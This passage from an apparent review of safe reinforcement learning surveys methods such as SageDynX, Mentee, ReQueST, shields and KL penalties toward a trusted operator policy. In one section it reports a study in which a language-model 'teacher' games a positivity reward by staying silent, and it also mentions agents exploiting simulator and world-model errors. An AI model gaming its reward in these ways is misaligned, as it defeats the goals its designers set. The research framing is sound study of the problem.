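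A second algorithm, SageDynX, also maximises reward. It replans as soon as it has a useful measurement, without first returning to the safe set, provided it still has a safe way back. It stops exploring once a pessimistic estimate of its reward is close enough to an optimistic one, even if the model is still inaccurate in places that don't matter for the task.

In simulation, Prajapat and colleagues used SageDynX to fly a drone along a heart-shaped path and to drive a racing car, with ten random seeds each. Its regret over the whole run was about a tenth that of two other agents, one that explored before starting the task and one that never updated its model. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real use. The drone had only six state variables and the car four, so the results do not establish that the method would work with camera images.

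This answers the objection about resets well, but the method needs more prior knowledge. The owners must know the limits and a region where the robot can remain safe. The noise must also have a known maximum. The limits must hold for every possible value of the noise, so the robot will never cross a bridge that has any chance of collapsing at random. When $L$ is greater than 1, the theoretical exploration time also grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

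### Penalising imagined accidents

Other methods give up some of these guarantees but handle more complex robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021), Thomas, Luo and Ma let engineers specify which states count as violations, such as a robot falling over. The agent must learn which other states make a violation unavoidable. For example, a car driving too fast towards a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but braking may no longer prevent a collision.

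Their method treats a violation in an imagined rollout as permanent and gives the agent a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. To find how large $C$ must be, suppose that a violation always follows within $H$ steps once it has become unavoidable. An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is therefore always better if

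$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.11 for a horizon of $H = 10$, 1.7 for $H = 100$ and 151 for $H = 500$. Longer horizons also need longer rollouts, in which model errors build up more. The method therefore suits dangers that become visible soon after the mistake.

The formula applies to environments without randomness, where an action either leads to a violation or doesn't. On the bridge, with rewards between 0 and 2 and $H = 1$, it requires a penalty of about 0.02 a day. At $p = 0.001$, this penalty lowers the value of always crossing from 181.8 to 181.6, so the robot still crosses every day. The penalty is large enough to deter the robot from crossing if disaster is certain, but it has almost no effect when the risk is small.

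Thomas and colleagues also prove a result for imperfect models. It applies when the model outputs a set of next states that always includes the real one, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. The agent's chosen action is then safe whenever some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

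The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), departs from this theory. It averages over an ensemble of models instead of using the worst one, because planning for the worst case seemed too conservative and seemed to harm exploration. It also collects its first data with a random policy. On four simulated robots with five runs each, SMBPO achieved similar or better rewards than several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations during training. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly but violated the limits more often. Raising $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning. These improvements are useful where a fall only ends the episode, but SMBPO still learned partly from real accidents.

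### Learning safely from images

For agents that learn from camera images, researchers have combined constraints with large world models. One approach uses a log barrier, which replaces the limit on cost with an extra term in the objective:

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta\,\log\!\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected reward and cost, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. With $\eta = 1$, it falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of added cost when 10 units of the budget remain, and at a rate of 10 when 0.1 remains. If the policy starts within the budget and the cost estimates are accurate, each update can stay within it.

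In 2024, As and colleagues combined this barrier with a Bayesian world model, which keeps several plausible versions of the dynamics. Their agent pursued only the task reward, and they later argued in the ActSafe paper that such a greedy agent can get stuck because nothing rewards it for gathering the data that would enlarge its permitted set. The image-based version of ActSafe keeps the barrier and adds a first stage that rewards the agent for exploring where the model is uncertain. On three navigation tasks with sparse rewards, it did much better than a greedy version and exceeded the safety limit only once.

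The ActSafe paper also compares its method with others on three Safety Gym tasks, using ten random seeds. LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a Bayesian world model, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but incurred much higher safety costs during training. SafeDreamer (2024) adds safety constraints to a Dreamer-style world model. The version tested, which adjusts its penalty for safety costs as it learns, generally did worse than both LAMBDA and ActSafe on reward and safety. ActSafe also had far fewer violations than Constrained Policy Optimization. ActSafe's own developers ran the comparison and tested only one version of SafeDreamer, so it is weak evidence about SafeDreamer as a whole.

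The image-based version of ActSafe is not proven to stay safe. It measures uncertainty by how much the recurrent world models in an ensemble disagree, and Berger and colleagues found that such disagreement can fall while an imagined rollout drifts from reality.

The low violation counts also leave out the beginning of training. Every agent in these image-based comparisons first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps to calibrate its model. The experimenters did not directly penalise unsafe behaviour during this period. As and colleagues justify this by noting that a network with random weights cannot ensure safety, and that real robots could collect such data under supervision. The warm-up is less than 5% of the total data, but it covers the period when the agent has learned least about which actions are unsafe.

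## Learning about danger from people, fallback policies and simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error is most likely to do harm early on, before it has learned which actions are dangerous. People often know this already, and they can act for the agent while it learns, answer its queries, or judge its plans before it carries them out. Engineers can also give the agent a fallback policy, or a place to practise, such as a simulator, where mistakes do no lasting damage.

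### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that never stop exploring end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then designed Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own initiative. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator, and learns from what follows.

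The probability of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. It has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and it measures learning by how far a period of mentoring would shift them. The probability is

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m\ge 1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,I_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $I_{m,k}$ is the amount that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. (At the start, $k$ cannot reach back further than the history does.) The weights add up to 1, so $\beta_t$ is always a valid probability. Including recent values of $I$ keeps $\beta_t$ up for long enough that Mentee sometimes hands over for the whole $m$ steps, which matters when a lesson takes several actions to complete.

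Two theorems hold if Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. First, the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero. Otherwise Mentee would keep learning a fixed amount forever, but it starts with only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run. By then Mentee correctly predicts how much reward the mentor's policy would get, so it would switch if its own policy got less.

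Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The agents initially gave every cell a one in four chance of being a trap, so Mentee had a strong reason to avoid unexplored cells even when the mentor was not in control.

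If the agent had held more hopeful beliefs, a mentor would not have protected it. Suppose the delivery robot's mentor always takes the road. If the robot thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.05, it will still cross the bridge the first time it acts for itself, as the Bayes-optimal robot did. Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent unknowns, so it does not infer, as a person might, that the mentor may have a reason to avoid the bridge. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee is safe only when exploring and might still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

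The second theorem also permits this, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation. Once the robot is lost, the mentor can do no better than Mentee.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A stricter comparison would start the mentor in the same state as the agent and let it choose its own actions from there. The agent's regret then grows at every step after it falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Benjamin Plaut and his collaborators have proved guarantees under this comparison for agents that ask for help.

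Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) began with a simpler problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. At each step, the agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action $a$ has some probability $\mu(x,a)$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps. The agent never observes $\mu$. Its goal is to do almost as well as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that shrinks as $T$ grows.

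The agent also needs some way to apply advice to situations it has not asked about. The team assumes "local generalization": if the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, then for any two situations

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

So using advice from a similar situation $x'$ can add only a little risk, in proportion to the distance between $x'$ and the current situation. If the mentor sent the robot across with a 20 kg load, crossing with 21 kg should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would have advised for 21 kg.

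This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose that situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.000025 when $L = 1$. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong in about half of them, which leaves it a roughly 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

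The mentor in that example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that ordinary methods could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weighted set of guesses about that policy, which it updates with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. Before acting on a guess, it looks for a close enough earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be, and the total added risk goes to zero as $T$ grows.

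*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It splits the agent's regret into two parts, using what the mentor's actions would have earned in the states the agent reached. One part comes from choosing worse actions in those states, and the other from reaching worse states. The earlier guarantee helps bound the second part, even though that part includes every later consequence of a mistake. Because the agent never observes $\mu$, it behaves identically whatever $\mu$ is, and the guarantee covers every suitable $\mu$ at once. This means $\mu$ can stand for the probabilities of moving to particular states. The regret over $T$ steps is then at most $T+1$ times the agent's total added risk in the simpler problem.

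Earlier results of this type required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about all of them. This result doesn't require the agent to see the same state twice. The drawback is the number of questions, which grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The table sets every other constant in the formula to 1, so it gives only a sense of scale.

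| Numbers describing a state, $n$ | Share of the first million steps on which the agent asks | Steps before that share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. Covering a space of many dimensions takes an enormous number of examples, and they suggest that records from before deployment could reduce the need for questions. Their algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, observe the state completely, and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. They do not consider it ready for practical use. The result is still important because it proves that an agent can become self-sufficient in a world with traps, without resets or a prior belief about how the world works.

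The guarantee is limited by how well the mentor performs. If the bridge is sound but the mentor always takes the road, the robot can match the mentor and still earn only 100 instead of 200.

In practice, recognising an unfamiliar situation may be harder than responding to it. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when it should do so. Rules based on an ensemble's disagreement, or on a learned boundary around familiar data, did no better than asking at random. One of the two best rules asked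 with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. Plaut points out that this rule depends on the wrong goal being harmless; a robot on the wrong bridge might come to harm before it asks for help.

### Judging imagined behaviour

A mentor helps when the agent is about to act, but people can also help earlier, by judging behaviour simulated in a world model. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes one such method, ReQueST. In earlier methods, people rated what an agent had actually done, so the agent had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could tell it that the state was unsafe.

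ReQueST starts with a world model trained on existing records, such as safe demonstrations or random actions. The method uses this model to construct imagined sequences of states and actions, a person gives each step a reward, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards. The designers choose the sequences to be informative:

- Some maximise the disagreement within an ensemble of reward predictors.
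- Some maximise predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the predictor wrongly likes.
- Some minimise predicted reward, which tends to produce unsafe states for the person to label.
- Some are as unlike earlier sequences as possible.

Once the person is satisfied with the reward predictor, a planner uses it together with the world model to choose real actions.

The first experiments used simulated people. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained from one corner of a square and was then tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learned from real behaviour in training never encountered the trap, because they reached the goal and stopped exploring. ReQueST generated hypothetical states in and around the trap, and the resulting agent learned to avoid it completely. On a car-racing game with images as input, ReQueST also earned much more reward than the comparison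 methods.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the idea with real people in a first-person game about collecting objects. People spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the world model, and another 10 hours giving feedback on imagined behaviour to teach it what people want. The agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, and hardly ever if mistakes by the human contractors are left out.

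This division of labour is a weakness because the person judges whether an imagined outcome is bad, but the model predicts that outcome. If the records contain only road trips, the model may predict that the robot will cross the bridge safely, and a person judging that outcome will approve. The person's feedback therefore still depends on off-policy prediction. It would be better to ask whether the plan was wise, because the person might recognise a rickety bridge even in a video where it holds. ReQueST is therefore best suited to cases where the model can already predict what will happen but the agent hasn't yet learned that people would object.

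Making the imagined behaviour more informative can also make it less realistic. Leike and Reddy found that the best balance varied by task, and they note that a good world model can be hard to obtain when the physics is complex.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the owners trust an operator, they could let the robot pursue reward but penalise it for departing from what the operator would do. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ between the robot's policy $\pi$ and the trusted policy $\tau$. It suits a safety constraint because it is infinite if the robot might do something the operator never would.

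Nobody can write down $\tau$, so designers instead train a predictor $\xi$ on records of the operator and penalise departures from $\xi$. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail even if $\xi$ is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Training makes $\xi$ give high probability to what the operator does, but does not force it to give zero probability to what the operator would never do. In a new situation, a careful predictor should not rule those actions out.

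Suppose the operator has taken the road on 1,000 clear mornings. The predictor gives a weight of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that the operator will use the bridge on the first foggy morning and every day after that. The clear mornings provide no evidence against this hypothesis, because it makes the same predictions for them as the truth does. When fog comes, the robot can adopt the hypothetical policy with a total divergence from the predictor of at most $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats (the natural unit of this divergence), however many times it crosses the bridge. Its divergence from the real operator would be infinite.

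Their theorem generalises this example. They study a predictor that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the greatest reward possible under the agent's predictions and stays within a modest distance of $\xi$. That distance depends mainly on the length of code needed to describe the goal and the unprecedented event, and it does not grow with the length of the agent's life. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

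Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the model Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when the agent established the pattern of silence. Continuing the pattern added little divergence, because a predictor gives another empty turn a high probability after several in a row.

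With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. That budget is enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain, and the team found it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its base model has not ruled out. It is weaker evidence for the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and the silence did no serious harm. The agent also learned by a model-free method, so the experiment tested the penalty, not planning with a world model.

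Changing the measure of distance would not help. With a limit of 1% on total variation distance, the agent could follow the operator 99% of the time and otherwise do whatever it expects to earn the most reward. It could do this even if the designers had a perfect copy of the operator.

The proposed alternative is to make the predictor pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that in fog the operator always takes the road under one hypothesis, but takes the bridge 10% of the time under another. The predictor then gives the road 90% and the bridge 0, and the remaining 10% is the probability of asking for help. As long as the true operator is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the true one. A limit on the divergence from this predictor is therefore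 at least as strict as the same limit on the divergence from the operator.

Nobody has tested this, because computing the set is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might replace it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers the relevant hypotheses before relying on it. An earlier theorem shows that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so asking becomes rare, though it may never stop. If the probability after $t$ steps is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes have a finite sum, but the agent still asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

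### Shields and safety filters

When no person is available to answer, the agent can hand over to a fallback policy. SOOPER does this based on predicted cost. A shield also overrides the agent, but it uses a formal description of the danger. Engineers write down which states count as failures and what each action could lead to, and a program works backwards from the failures. It marks every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a failure, then every state from which it can't be sure of avoiding the marked states, and repeats this until no new states are marked. During operation, the shield replaces any action that could lead to a marked state.

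Suppose a robot is driving towards a ledge and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step before each move. From a speed of 3, it needs 3 metres to stop, because it moves 2 metres and then 1. If only 2 metres are left, it has not fallen yet but can no longer avoid falling. If the robot is 5 metres from the ledge at a speed of 2, the shield lets it keep that speed but blocks it from speeding up, because moving at a speed of 3 would leave it 2 metres from the ledge.

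Shielding is reliable if the description is right, and it works with any learning algorithm. But it doesn't supply knowledge that the description lacks. A shield that forbids any chance of collapse keeps the delivery robot off every bridge with $p > 0$, and one that permits a small chance works only if somebody specifies $p$.

Recovery RL instead learns which actions are dangerous from data. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to get away from danger. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that an action will eventually lead to a violation. If that estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts in place of the task policy. Engineers can train the critic beforehand on records that include violations. They might collect these records under controlled conditions.

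The critic's estimate depends on which policy is assumed to act next. If the assumed policy returns the robot to the road after each crossing, the critic can permit one crossing after another, which is the loophole in SOOPER's switching rule. The critic can also easily assign the bridge a risk of zero if its training records contain no collapse.

Some hazards are hard to describe in equations, such as a tray of cups that is about to tip over. Recent safety filters handle these with a learned world model, which compresses camera images into an internal state $z$ and predicts the next one, $f(z,a)$. People label examples of failure, and a classifier learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures and positive otherwise. The filter then computes

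$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the lowest score along the best path from it. A negative value means that no sequence of actions avoids failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. When the agent proposes an action that leads to a state whose value is too low, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest value.

That substitution allows model exploitation. Suppose the model predicts a safety value of 0.2 for braking, 0.3 for turning left and 0.9 for turning onto a track that no record covers. The filter would choose the track, because searching for the highest predicted safety favours overestimates just as searching for the highest reward does. Some filters therefore treat an action as a failure if the model's epistemic uncertainty about it exceeds a limit, giving it a negative value whatever the model predicts.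 In this example, such a filter would reject the track and turn left.

This applies the idea behind MOReL's HALT state while the agent is operating, and it depends on the same imperfect estimates of uncertainty. Engineers often choose the uncertainty limit using familiar data. If 5% of familiar predictions exceed the limit, they know how often the filter will raise a false alarm, but not how many dangerous predictions it will let through. In a completely unfamiliar place, every action may count as a failure, so the filter has no safe action to choose.

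A fallback policy can be as simple as quitting the task. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Telling the models exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The instructions also drew attention to risk, so the option of quitting may not explain the whole gain. For a physical robot, though, stopping can be dangerous, for example in the middle of a weak bridge.

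Plaut and a collaborator have also studied when an agent with a safe fallback should risk using its trained policy. In their model, falling back always earns 0, while the trained policy earns a positive reward in familiar situations but may lose a lot in unfamiliar ones. The agent tries the trained policy only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and stops using it wherever it turns out to do badly. If the reward changes gradually with distance, the agent's average regret goes to zero without a mentor. However, the theorem assumes that each new situation is an independent random draw, which excludes traps, because a bad action reduces reward but never affects what comes next.

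### When an override corrupts the data

When an override replaces the agent's proposed action, the replay buffer has to record the action the robot carried out. Suppose the delivery robot proposes the bridge on 302 mornings, and each time a shield sends it by road. If the software stores the proposed action, the buffer will contain 302 safe "crossings", the number needed to conclude with 95% confidence that the bridge is better than the road, even though the robot has never been on the bridge.

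The recorded reward on those days is 1, so the bridge will look no better than the road. But a planner given the true reward of 2 for a successful crossing will value the bridge at 200. This does no harm while the shield is in place, but it becomes dangerous if the owners decide from the excellent record that they no longer need the shield.

Let $g(s,a)$ be the action that the robot carries out when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. A model trained on records of proposed actions learns $T(s' \mid s, g(s,a))$, which describes the environment and the shield together rather than the environment alone. It predicts well under the current shield but can be wrong under any other, so changing the shield creates an off-policy problem even if the agent's own policy stays the same.

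Off-policy evaluation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 robots each make one delivery and propose the bridge with probability one half, and a shield overrules all 500 or so that do. Analysts who mistook the proposals for crossings would estimate the risk of a crossing at zero, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.6%. The correct behaviour policy includes the shield, so it crosses with probability zero and the data support no estimate of the risk.

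The remedy is to store the proposed action, the executed action and the source of the override. The world model should learn from the executed action. A policy that will always work behind the same shield can reasonably learn from its proposals, since the shield is part of its environment. Designers should keep that training data separate from the world model's. If the policy learns only from executed actions, it may go on proposing the bridge every morning, because its training data contains no sign that the proposal was bad. A separate penalty for being overruled can fix this. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, makes a similar separation, learning about the environment from every executed action and about the mentor only from actions that the mentor chose.

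Accurate records can still be misleading if people intervene selectively, like the operator who allowed crossings only on calm days. A shield that works perfectly leaves no evidence about the danger it prevents, so its designers need another way to check whether it is stricter than necessary.

### Practice in simulators and sandboxes

In a simulator, the robot can collapse the bridge repeatedly without causing real damage. It can learn to brake, steer and recover from mistakes before it operates in the real world, and engineers can observe failures that they would never permit there. The fallback policies that SOOPER used on its race car came partly from practice in a simulator.

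But a simulator is also a model, and a policy trained in it is chosen for doing well under that model. Cohen and colleagues list exploiting simulation errors among the known ways that maximising reward goes wrong. If the engineers set $p$ too low, further training in the simulator will not correct it. Unlike a learned model's errors, a simulator's errors come from the engineers' assumptions as well as from gaps in the data. A simulator can therefore correctly predict a collapse that nobody has recorded, but it can also be wrong about a road that the robot has used every day.

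One response is to randomise the simulator, so that each practice episode uses different values for quantities the engineers are unsure of, such as friction, mass or the strength of the bridge. The policy has to cope with all of them, which discourages tricks that work only for one setting. This does not necessarily make the policy cautious. If half the episodes use $p = 0.001$ and half use $p = 0.05$, always crossing has an average value of 106.9, so the robot learns to cross.

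A pessimistic simulator would train the policy against the worst plausible setting. Crossing is then worth 31.9, so the robot keeps to the road. The result depends heavily on which settings the engineers consider plausible. If they include a bridge that collapses half the time, the robot will avoid every bridge, and if they leave out the true setting, pessimism over the others gives no guarantee.

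Randomised practice is more useful when the robot can find out which setting it is in. Suppose weak bridges visibly sway in the simulator. The robot can learn to check the deck first and cross only if it is still, which raises the average value to 140.9 because it gets 181.8 on the strong bridge and 100 from the road otherwise. This habit is valuable in reality if weak bridges sway there too, but if they don't, the robot will have learned to treat a still deck as a sign of a strong bridge when it isn't one.

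A sandbox uses the real equipment or software but limits the consequences of mistakes. A robot might cross the actual bridge on a safety line, or a program might work on a copy of a database. This removes most of the guesswork about physics, and if the line always holds and the owners can repair the bridge, the robot can make its 302 test crossings without the risk of being lost. But containment changes the task, because designers often make a sandbox safe by removing the parts that could have caused harm. A line that supports some of the robot's weight makes the bridge look stronger than it is, and a copied database has no customers who depend on it.

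Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of practice to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that she can survive her mistakes, perhaps with a broken arm. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Plaut and colleagues doubt that practice alone can prepare a sufficiently general agent, because it will eventually meet something that its training did not include. They suggest studying how an agent could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. A sandbox could deliberately supply such experiences, and would work best for hazards that give some warning before they become fatal.
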